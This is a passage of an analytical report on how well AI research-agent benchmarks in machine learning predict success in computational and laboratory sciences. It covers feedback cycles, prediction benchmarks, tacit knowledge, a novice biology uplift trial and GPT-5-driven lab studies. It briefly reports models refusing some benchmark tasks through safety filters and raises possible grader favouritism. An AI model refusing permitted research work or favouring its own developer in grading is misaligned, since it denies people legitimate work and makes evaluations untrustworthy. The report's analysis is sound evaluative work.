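The first step is to turn the paper's text, drawings and dimensions into a three-dimensional model in HFSS, with a port wherever the phone's circuits feed an antenna. HFSS divides the space around the model into small tetrahedra, solves the equations of electromagnetism on them, and repeats this with a finer division until the answer stops changing. Claude Opus 5 did this properly. Its two models took five and seven rounds and ended with more than half a million tetrahedra each, and the computed response changed by less than 0.01 in the last round.

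The agent then has to extract the quantities that the paper reports. Several of these were correct, including some of the criteria for how well the antennas avoid interfering with one another, but the central result was wrong. An antenna is useful only if it radiates most of the power fed to it, and a poor electrical match sends power back into the circuit. In both agents' simulations, the efficiency and the reflected power at 3.45 GHz, the frequency that matters here, fell outside the required ranges.

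GPT-6 Astra defined a critical length in its script but never used it in the model, so its simulation was accurate for a different antenna. Refining the mesh cannot reveal such an error, because it tests only whether HFSS has solved the specified problem. The agent could see the paper's reported values, so it could have noticed the mismatch, but it would still have had to work out which of its many modelling choices was responsible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns on this task, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 187, and scored 15.3%.

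Other attempts failed at using the simulation software. In a task on coupling light into a chip, Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score (83.6%) of the agents UniPat AI discusses, but one of its simulations returned no valid numbers. An agent with good general programming skills can still lack experience with a particular simulator and its conventions.

These results are limited evidence about transfer because UniPat AI did not give the same agents machine learning papers in the same format. The low rate of full reproduction could come from the change of field, or from a strict threshold that would produce similarly low rates in machine learning. PaperBench uses machine learning papers, but its launch scores come from models about a year and a half older, and its rubrics were different.

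The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged every criterion that needed scientific interpretation, although it was also one of the ten agents and came from the same developer as the winner. UniPat AI added automatic checks and tested the grading on valid and deliberately corrupted submissions. This reduces the risk of error but does not rule out favouritism. Claude Opus 5 took over the 11.8% of tasks that Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable 5.1's score in the table partly reflects Opus 5's work. UniPat AI also selected the tasks, ran the agents and reported the results itself. It has released 12 of the tasks and withheld the rest to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot yet check most of the benchmark.

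### Two replication tests with opposite results

Similar benchmarks can give very different impressions of the same ability. CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench both test whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers outside machine learning. CORE-Bench's maintainers have declared it solved, while the best agent on ReplicationBench scored 22%.

In CORE-Bench, an agent must run the code that researchers released with a paper in computer science, social science or medicine, then answer questions about the output. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tracks the benchmark's hardest level. Its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives a score of 42.2% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives 77.8% for that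 combination. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the maintainers checked his results and corrected some grading errors by hand. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* now says that the benchmark is solved.

Most daily work in astrophysics is already computational. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. The agent receives the data and the paper with the answers removed, and has to write the analysis itself. An easy task is to count the stars in a satellite's catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest is to write the part of a cosmological simulation that computes gravitational forces between particles, then measure its error. The agent passes if its numbers match the expected answers within a tolerance that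 the paper's authors set.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on ReplicationBench, 22%, but it scored 62.2% on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. Part of this gap comes from the scaffold, because Ye and colleagues used a simple one and their agents often stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically used 40 minutes of the six hours allowed. If a better scaffold raised its ReplicationBench score in the same proportion as Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, it would score about 41%, still well below 62%.

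The rest of the gap is probably due to the choices the agent has to make. The code in a CORE-Bench task already contains the original researchers' choices about which data to exclude, which method to use and in what order to apply the steps. The agent still has to install old software and read the results, but this is mostly engineering. In ReplicationBench, the agent has to make those choices from the paper's text. Ye and colleagues found that agents left out steps that required knowledge of astrophysics, or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one even when the paper described the whole procedure. They add that a non-expert might not notice these errors.

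The type of task may therefore matter more than the field. Agents start without the original code in both PaperBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, and ReplicationBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19%. The two benchmarks award points differently, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. Still, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can replicate work in astrophysics would probably learn more from a from-scratch test in machine learning than from CORE-Bench, even though CORE-Bench covers several fields. Both astrophysics scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

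### Scorable targets and modelling choices

The evidence from computational science supports a distinction, across disciplines, between problems with a scorable target and problems in which choosing the model is itself the scientific work. Biologists, for example, have agreed on datasets and metrics for batch integration, so an agent can try hundreds of programs and keep the best. Aygün and colleagues similarly distinguish their own work on improving predictive programs from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes, though they believe ERA is moving towards discovery.

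Battery research involves both kinds of problem. Bisht and colleagues discuss solid electrolytes, which would replace the liquids that carry lithium ions through today's batteries. Predicting how well a known material conducts ions from a table of past measurements is a scorable problem, and an agent with strong Kaggle skills should do well on it. But a useful electrolyte must also be stable where it touches the electrodes and practical to manufacture. No single number that a computer can readily calculate covers all of this, so someone has to decide which property is holding the technology back.

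Simulation still requires judgement. Density functional theory, a common method, estimates a material's energy from an approximate description of its electrons. A calculation takes hours and gives only indirect evidence of whether the material is stable. If a battery material's measured conductivity later disagrees with the prediction, the cause may be a faulty sample, a poor approximation or a wrong idea of how the ions move. A researcher with the wrong idea could keep improving the predicted score without getting closer to a working battery.

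Machine learning research benchmarks should therefore be a reasonable guide to how well an agent will do on scorable problems in other fields, if it has enough computing power and can find the relevant methods in the literature. They are a poorer guide when the agent has to choose the model of the system. The antenna task shows a mild form of this difficulty, because the paper had already supplied the question, the design and the expected answer.

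When researchers agree on a metric and publish the data, they turn part of a field into scorable problems that agents like ERA can start working on immediately. Aygün and colleagues warn that ERA lowers the expertise needed for sophisticated computational work in sensitive domains as well as beneficial ones.

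## Slow, costly and noisy feedback

The feedback cycle is the time from choosing an experiment to learning its result. It can be a few minutes in a Kaggle competition and weeks in a laboratory, where cells have to grow and reactions have to finish. A long cycle delays the work and requires different abilities, because an agent that gets few results has to choose its experiments well.

### Rounds of learning

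An agent learns in rounds. It runs an experiment, sees the result and uses it to choose the next one. The number of rounds is

$$\text{rounds} = \frac{\text{total time}}{\text{cycle time}}$$

Ten-minute runs are realistic for small machine learning tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) told agents working on MLE-bench tasks to aim for less than ten minutes per run. An agent can do 48 ten-minute runs in eight hours, one after another. A biologist whose assay (a laboratory test, such as one measuring how well a drug kills bacteria) takes two weeks gets 13 rounds in 26 weeks.

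Laboratories partly make up for slow feedback by running many samples at once. A standard plate has 96 wells, so 13 full plates give 1,248 measurements. But a biologist still gets only 13 rounds of feedback, and has to choose all 96 samples on a plate before seeing any of their results.

How much the extra samples help depends on the problem. If the biologist already knows that the dose matters, one plate can test 96 doses and come close to the best one in a single round. Extra wells help much less when one fault hides the next. Suppose contaminated growth medium is killing the cells. The biologist can't discover that the dye also fails to bind to them until the cells survive. Five such faults in a row would take at least five rounds, which is 50 minutes with ten-minute runs and ten weeks with the assay.

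Short cycles also make it practical to try many poor ideas. On RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions over ten times faster than human experts. Most scored close to zero, but a few did very well. If one idea in 20 works and an agent tries one per round, it has a 91% chance of at least one success in 48 rounds and a 49% chance in 13. To reach 91% in 13 rounds, about one idea in six would have to work. A benchmark with short cycles can therefore give a high score to an agent whose ideas fail too often for slower work.

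### Repeating a measurement

Results also vary by chance, so a researcher has to repeat an experiment to know whether a change really helped. A standard rule gives the number of samples needed in each of two groups:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurements and $\Delta$ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 16 is rounded and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation, $\sigma$, takes 16 samples per group, and detecting half that difference takes 64 per group, or 128 in total.

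In machine learning, 128 ten-minute runs take about 21 hours on one machine, or ten minutes on 128 machines, and nobody has to watch them. Small tasks can also have little noise. Bansal and colleagues had two models write code for the same 66 ideas. In 25 cases the two versions got identical scores, and in 58 they differed by at most a quarter of the typical spread of results on that task. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea in their main dataset only once, so they don't know how much of each measured change was noise.

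A biologist may need 128 separately grown cultures for the same comparison. Filling 96 wells from one flask does not provide 96 independent samples, because anything odd about that flask affects every well. If the laboratory can prepare 16 independent cultures per round, the comparison takes eight of the 13 rounds. That leaves too few rounds to check every promising result this way, so the biologist has to judge which ones to check. Agents get little practice at that judgement on RE-Bench, where the scoring function usually returns the true score on request.

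### How much faster thinking helps

Even an agent that reasons perfectly can only speed up the part of a project that consists of reasoning. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs that run on many processors, gives the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work shared between people and AI agents. If a fraction $p$ of a project's time is thinking, and an agent does that part $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

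$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

As $k$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$. If thinking takes 20% of the time, instant thinking makes the project at most 1.25 times faster. A 50-week project with ten weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of laboratory work would still take 40 weeks. If thinking took 90% of the time, instant thinking could make the project ten times faster.

Robots could shorten the laboratory work as well. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed reported gains and estimated that future systems could speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical tasks by as much as 25 times. At those speeds, the 50-week project would take 40.1 weeks if only the cognitive tasks were faster, and 1.7 weeks if both were. However, Hebenstreit and colleagues expect biological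 constraints, infrastructure and the need for human oversight to severely limit the physical speedup. Eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design or execution of experiments.

Some physical experiments already have fairly short cycles. One automated chemistry system in the review ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. If every batch was full, that is 43 batches, nearly as many rounds as ten-minute training runs would allow in eight hours. Cycle time therefore depends more on the experiment than on the field. Experiments that depend on cell division, for example, can't be made much faster by having a robot work overnight.

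### How an agent finds out that it is wrong

Bisht and colleagues argue more generally that autonomous research gets harder as evidence that an idea is wrong becomes more costly and less complete. Mathematics is at the easy end because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts the proof or lists its errors in detail within seconds. Discovering new materials is at the hard end because simulations give only indirect evidence, and an attempt at synthesis can take months and produce results that still need interpreting.

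Fast feedback can still be incomplete. To measure how well a solid battery electrolyte conducts ions, researchers record an impedance spectrum, which shows how the sample resists alternating current at different frequencies. The spectrum combines the effects of ion movement through the crystals, resistance at the boundaries between them and any poor contact with the electrodes. A low conductivity reading could therefore come from a poor material or a poor contact, and an agent would have to work out which, even if the measurement took only a second.

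Sometimes a real signal looks like a mistake. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible for a crystal. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years. The material turned out to be a quasicrystal, whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats exactly. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded Shechtman's diffraction pattern.

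Feedback from machine learning benchmarks costs about as much as feedback in mathematics, but it is less complete. A validation score arrives within minutes and can show that a change made the model worse, but not why.

Recent progress in mathematics fits the argument. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the degree–diameter problem. The task is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and can reach any other in a limited number of steps. A computer can check a proposed network exactly. A public table lists the record for 126 versions of the problem, and its log shows 192 new records across 80 versions in 2026 up to 7 October. DeBardeleben warns that the older log entries are incomplete and that the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. The example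 also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because mathematics differs from materials science in many other ways.

### Predicting a result instead of measuring it

An agent that could predict results reliably would avoid much of the delay. If its thinking took no time, the 50-week project would take 40 weeks, and ruling out half of the experiments would reduce that to 20. Slow feedback would then matter much less, and skill at reasoning would matter more.

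Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tested 15 models on this ability with 405 tasks from 33 sub-fields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each task describes a real experiment from a paper that appeared after March 2025, and the model has to predict its outcome. Depending on the task, the model chooses from a set of answers, gives an explanation or gives a number, which has to fall within a range that experts set. The models could not search the web.

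The models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right. Sehwag and colleagues matched human experts to tasks in their own areas, and the experts got about 20% right. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the benchmark, so guessing on those alone would earn roughly 10% to 13% overall. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever their confidence or feasibility rating. If a laboratory skipped ten experiments and relied on predictions instead, about two of the predictions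 would be wrong if an expert had rated the results very predictable, and about eight if the laboratory had chosen the ten that a model was surest of.

Models scored higher on the questions that experts rated as more feasible. They could often predict the results that were predictable, but could not identify which ones those were. Experts' predictions could not replace many experiments either. The group of questions on which experts scored 80% can make up no more than about a fifth of the total, because they scored about 20% overall and 5% even on the questions they thought impossible.

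The newest models tested in SciPredict date from late 2025 and had no tools. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) gave newer agents a GPU, web access and up to eight hours per task. In each task, the agents ranked a set of experiments by expected result, such as the yield of a reaction with different additives. One hundred tasks came from recent papers, and the agents were not allowed to look up the answers. The other 16 came from unpublished experiments. Each ranking's score was its correlation with the measured order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.

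Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published experiments, 0.478, but safety filters stopped it on most of the chemistry, biology and medicine tasks, so it was scored on only 44 of the 100. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 on all 100. Across all agents, a typical run ordered 64% of pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help decide what to try first, but not to replace the measurement.

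How well the agents predicted a result depended heavily on what the laboratory measured. In one unpublished series, every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking liquid electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. When the agents ranked the same kind of solution by the range of voltages it can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07. An agent could replace some conductivity experiments, but its predictions about voltage would be no better than chance.

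GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at its highest reasoning effort as at medium effort, but scored no higher. On MLE-bench, by contrast, Pro² Agent won more medals with 48 hours than with 24. The comparison is loose, but extra hours on MLE-bench's Kaggle tasks bring new results, while the agents in these tests received no measurements. The agents' answers also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the experiments (0.33), so taking the most common answer from several models would often repeat a shared mistake.

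Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test in machine learning. They collected 288 ideas, each for changing a solution to one of eight MLE-bench tasks, ran them all and asked models to predict the new scores. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the outcomes (a correlation of 0.70), and it got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. The table compares the three models that appear in both tests, each at its highest reasoning effort.

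| Model | Correlation, machine learning ideas | Rank correlation, published laboratory experiments | Laboratory tasks scored, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 0.41 | 100 |

All three did better on machine learning, but the tests differ too much to attribute the gap to the field. Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would worsen the score as well as ideas that would improve it, which makes the outcomes more spread out and easier to predict. Tu and colleagues removed experiments with an obvious trend and chose many of their tasks partly because they proved difficult in trial runs, which mainly used GPT-6 Astra.

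Reasoning effort had different effects in the two tests. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ on machine learning ideas rose from 0.28 at the lowest setting to 0.38 at the highest. One possible reason is that the model could read the complete code of the system it was reasoning about, whereas no file describes everything that affects a reaction or a cell.

An agent on a Kaggle task has little need to predict which ideas will work, because it can run ten of them in under two hours. An agent that predicts badly can therefore still score highly on a machine learning benchmark, so the score is weak evidence of a skill that becomes valuable when experiments are slow.

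### Forty ingredients and a budget

Alloy, the companion to ARIA's invented worlds, tests what agents do when experiments carry a penalty. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes it as a materials problem with 40 base compounds that interact in unexpected ways. The agent sets the level of each compound between 0 and 1, and a simulator returns estimates of the mixture's conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The best possible material is worth 100 points. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each one after that lowers the score.

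Rowstron and Chadha add noise to the estimates but grade the final mixture without it, so a lucky reading can mislead an agent. If 100 mixtures were equally good, the best-looking one would on average appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than it was. A careful agent measures a promising mixture again before relying on it, even though that uses an experiment.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each setup 50 times. In the simplest, the agent called the instruments directly. Others let it write its own programs, keep general advice from earlier runs, or both. For comparison, they also built an optimiser by hand, knowing the problem in advance. They found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting the agents write programs or keep advice.

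The models used code very differently. Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments. Its programs often fitted statistical models to the data and searched huge numbers of candidate mixtures. Many of its programs ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 ran about 35 experiments, or about 22 when it could also keep advice from earlier runs. In one run, it used the 15 free experiments, kept the best mixture, tested small changes to it and stopped after 21 experiments.

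If experiments were free, Gemini 3.1's approach would be the better one. When they take time or money, each experiment after the fifteenth reduces its lead. If each took two weeks, running 159 in sequence would take about six years. The same models can therefore look better or worse depending on how much time or money an experiment takes, and a benchmark where experiments take almost none favours models that run many of them.

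Alloy only partly tests Bisht and colleagues' argument. It makes experiments costly and noisy, but the simulator returns results immediately and labels all four properties, so the agent never has to wait or work out what a reading means. Rowstron and Chadha also did not run the same agents on machine learning research tasks, so their results can't show whether an agent that does well on MLE-bench would do well on a budget.

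### Training runs that take months

Machine learning also has slow and costly experiments. If training a leading model takes three months, a developer can train four a year in sequence, while a biologist with a two-week assay can run 26 rounds. Bansal and colleagues point out that one experiment in AI research may mean training a new model, which makes choosing the wrong idea expensive. They add that their own eight tasks were all small. Wijk and colleagues say that RE-Bench has clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering. On this view, machine learning and biology differ only in degree, and benchmarks mislead because their tasks are short.

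This reply is right about cycle time, so the evidence in this section counts mainly against benchmarks with short tasks. Choosing well among a few large training runs takes much the same judgement that a biologist needs, so skill in machine learning research could carry over to slow sciences. Scores on ten-minute tasks would still be poor evidence of that skill, and for the same reason they would be poor evidence of ability in frontier AI research.

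The reply is weaker on how complete the feedback is. Developers can monitor a model's error throughout training, and if it goes wrong they can stop, load a saved copy and change a setting. Many laboratory measurements can be made only at the end of an experiment or destroy the sample. Developers can also test an idea on small models many times a day before paying for a large run, although what works on a small model may fail on a large one. Biologists similarly use cell cultures before testing on animals, but those experiments take days.

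Evaluators could test the reply by limiting the number of runs on existing machine learning benchmarks and checking whether the ranking of agents changes. Pro² Agent uses about five runs per task, while MARS uses more than 70. A medal won in five runs is better evidence of ability in a science that allows 13 rounds than a medal won in 70, so benchmarks would be more informative about other sciences if they reported the number of runs beside the score.

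## Laboratory work, materials and unwritten know-how

Even an agent that chose experiments perfectly would need someone to carry them out. Laboratory sciences depend on physical skill, practical know-how that few people write down, and access to materials, instruments and permits. Machine learning research benchmarks largely leave these out.

Each gap could limit a model's research ability, which is how well it chooses experiments and interprets the results, or only its opportunity to use that ability. The model lacks only opportunity if it would do good research when given a well-equipped laboratory and staff who do exactly what it asks. If its own decisions would still make the research go badly, it lacks ability.

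By this test, a lack of physical skill mostly limits opportunity. A biologist who injures her hands can still run a laboratory by telling other people what to do. A lack of access also limits opportunity. A physicist who loses time on a particle accelerator still understands just as much physics, and a licence to hold radioactive material changes only what a laboratory may do. But researchers have to plan around what they can get, and a model is planning badly if its experiments repeatedly require reagents nobody sells.

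Missing know-how is harder to classify. Some of it is manual technique, such as how firmly to mix a sample, which skilled staff can supply. Some of it is judgement, such as suspecting that a poor electrical contact caused a surprising reading. A model without that judgement will misread results even with good staff.

### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by doing and seldom write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. Bisht and colleagues apply his argument to laboratories, where an experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean or that a curve has the wrong shape but cannot fully explain why.

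In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads by following British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. No team succeeded from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, and some teams failed even with that contact. The papers were correct but left out knowledge that the builders did not realize they had.

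Failed experiments, like abandoned hypotheses, seldom appear in print because journals prefer positive results, as Bisht and colleagues note. In battery research, several groups may have tried and dropped the same family of materials without anyone reporting it. A model trained on the literature could then confidently recommend that family. Unlike Polanyi's tacit knowledge, failed attempts are something researchers could write down. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), cited by Bisht and colleagues, trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The conditions it chose for making new compounds worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. Models could therefore learn from failures if laboratories shared them, but more published papers would not help. For tacit knowledge, Bisht and colleagues suggest videos of laboratory work with comments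 by experienced researchers.

Machine learning also has unwritten know-how and unpublished failures, but fast feedback lets an agent on a Kaggle task rediscover many of them itself. An agent in chemistry could spend months repeating mistakes that other groups made years ago. So a high score on a machine learning benchmark doesn't show that an agent can work without this knowledge in a field where it is slow to rebuild.

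### A trial with 153 novices

A lack of tacit knowledge may hold beginners back, and it is unclear whether an AI model that knows the literature can make up for it. Uplift trials test this by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far in a physical laboratory.

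In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks. The tasks model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that is not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the web but not AI. The organisers gave both groups goals without instructions, and a stock list that included irrelevant reagents. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

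The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. The table compares this with what people had expected, and adds the results for growing cells, where the two groups differed most.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as Hong and colleagues assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
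| Core sequence, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

With only nine successes in total, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is stronger evidence against the large benefit that the planners assumed than against a small one.

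Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate disadvantage, and they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Other results also point to a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

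More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to be difficult for beginners because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. At least some of these skills are therefore easier to learn alone than experts had assumed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to put into words.

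Assembling DNA was much harder, and participants' poor manual skills were only part of the reason. The models also often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but chose the correct ones about equally often. The sequence errors are a weakness in the models that would have existed even with expert staff.

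Even so, the trial is poor evidence about how well a model can do research, because it measured what novices achieved with help. The participants decided what to ask, whether to believe the answer and what to report back. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, so their models gave advice about cells without any pictures of them. Beginners who asked the wrong questions could get little help from a model with excellent research skills, and a model with none could still help a lot by explaining standard procedures clearly. The tasks also had known solutions, so nobody had to form a hypothesis about nature.

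The trial also provides little evidence about how hard it is to obtain a laboratory and materials, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and everything needed for the work. Someone acting alone would have a harder time. In other ways, the trial probably underestimates today's risk, because the models date from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and tools made for biology have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design.

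### Written tests of laboratory skills

A written test comes closer to measuring the model's own ability, because the score doesn't depend on a novice's work. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 biology research tasks, including finding facts in papers and patents, querying databases, working with DNA sequences, planning how to assemble DNA and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

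To write the questions about mistakes, an expert takes a real procedure, changes one thing so that it would fail, and describes the failure. The model has to find the change. This tests some of the troubleshooting knowledge that people usually acquire at the bench. But in these questions the fault is always in the written procedure. A researcher whose experiment fails doesn't know whether the cause is the procedure, a bad batch of reagent or her own technique, and working that out is often the hard part.

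Leading models from around the end of 2025 scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on an earlier version of the benchmark, which models had begun to saturate. By late 2025, models had passed the score of human experts on the earlier version's questions about assembling DNA. Months before, novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had received wrong sequences from models chosen partly for their scores on questions of this kind. The models were not all the same, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a high score on written questions can be weak evidence that a model will help at the bench.

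Laurent and colleagues also give a likely reason for the sequence errors. Models are unreliable with long DNA sequences on their own and do much better when they can run code. Part of the gap in the trial may therefore have come from a lack of software, which is easier to fix than a lack of tacit knowledge.

Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out wet-lab work (handling physical samples), ambiguous goals, and iteration over days or weeks. For example, software grades the plans for assembling DNA, and nobody carries them out. LABBench2 is a better guide than a machine learning benchmark to what a model knows about biology, but both omit much the same parts of laboratory research.

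### GPT-5 with scientists carrying out its experiments

Two studies by OpenAI and partner companies come close to the thought experiment in which a model directs a laboratory. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve molecular cloning, a routine method in which biologists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy the result. The score was the number of correct copies from a fixed amount of DNA.

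GPT-5 worked on the joining step for five rounds. In each round it proposed eight to ten changes, scientists tried them, and the best results went into the next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed template, and people answered the model's clarifying questions but gave it no advice. For the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, GPT-5 made 13 proposals in a single round and received no feedback.

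The best changes to the two steps together produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method, which the scientists confirmed in three repeat experiments. The change to the joining step gave a 2.6-fold gain on its own, and the change to the uptake step gave a 36-fold gain. Most of the improvement came from one good suggestion out of 13, and learning from results over several rounds contributed much less. The successful suggestion was a simple change in how people handle the bacteria. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile, although other researchers had reported a similar idea. In this case, that caution was apparently holding people back, and a model that proposed the change anyway did better.

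The smaller gain shows more research skill. GPT-5 suggested adding two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method, and explained why they should work as a pair. OpenAI then tested each protein alone and found that it made the reaction worse than the standard method, which supports GPT-5's explanation as well as the result. OpenAI does not expect the new reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes.

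Noise affected the study much as it did in the simulated Alloy benchmark. In the first screening, the scientists measured each proposal only once. When they retested the eight best, many showed smaller effects, and the strongest confirmed result came from the fifth round. The scientists also postponed any proposal that needed a reagent they did not have in stock.

### GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory

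In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a mixture that contains the machinery of broken-up cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, the robots mixed them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced, and the results went back to the model. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project, which took six months.

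The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for an earlier team's best published mixture, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the earlier figures from that team's publication instead of running its mixture alongside their own, so differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gain.

The design also makes it hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. Results jumped in the fourth round, after the model had gained access to the web, a computer and the paper that described the earlier record, and after Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. No comparison changed only one of these, so their effects can't be separated.

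In the first round, GPT-5 flagged that results from supposedly identical samples varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff, who knew the equipment, fixed the cause. They tested the ingredients by hand and changed several so that they stayed dissolved and the machines could dispense them accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. It also suggested various enzymes, but Ginkgo could not buy most of them. Software checked every design before the robots ran it, and Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check. Partly because of this screening, only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, a unit-conversion mistake left every mixture with nothing but two sugars.

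OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. Smith and colleagues tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the new mixtures, and six reached amounts that a standard test could detect.

Both studies gave GPT-5 a single number to improve, as a Kaggle competition does. They are good evidence that a model can apply that skill to physical experiments when other people supply the laboratory, even with only five or six rounds of feedback, but not that it could choose the question. Neither study tested several models with different machine learning scores, so they can't show that a better score predicts better laboratory results. GPT-5's medal rate on MLE-bench was about half that of the best agents in 2026, so a score at that level does not show that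 a model would be useless in a laboratory.

More recent models have succeeded at designing molecules. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic ran the study on its own models and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, still planned to publish further measurements to confirm the figures. Designing a binder is computational work until the final test, so this result is better evidence of ability in computational research than of laboratory skill.

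### A disputed enzyme discovery

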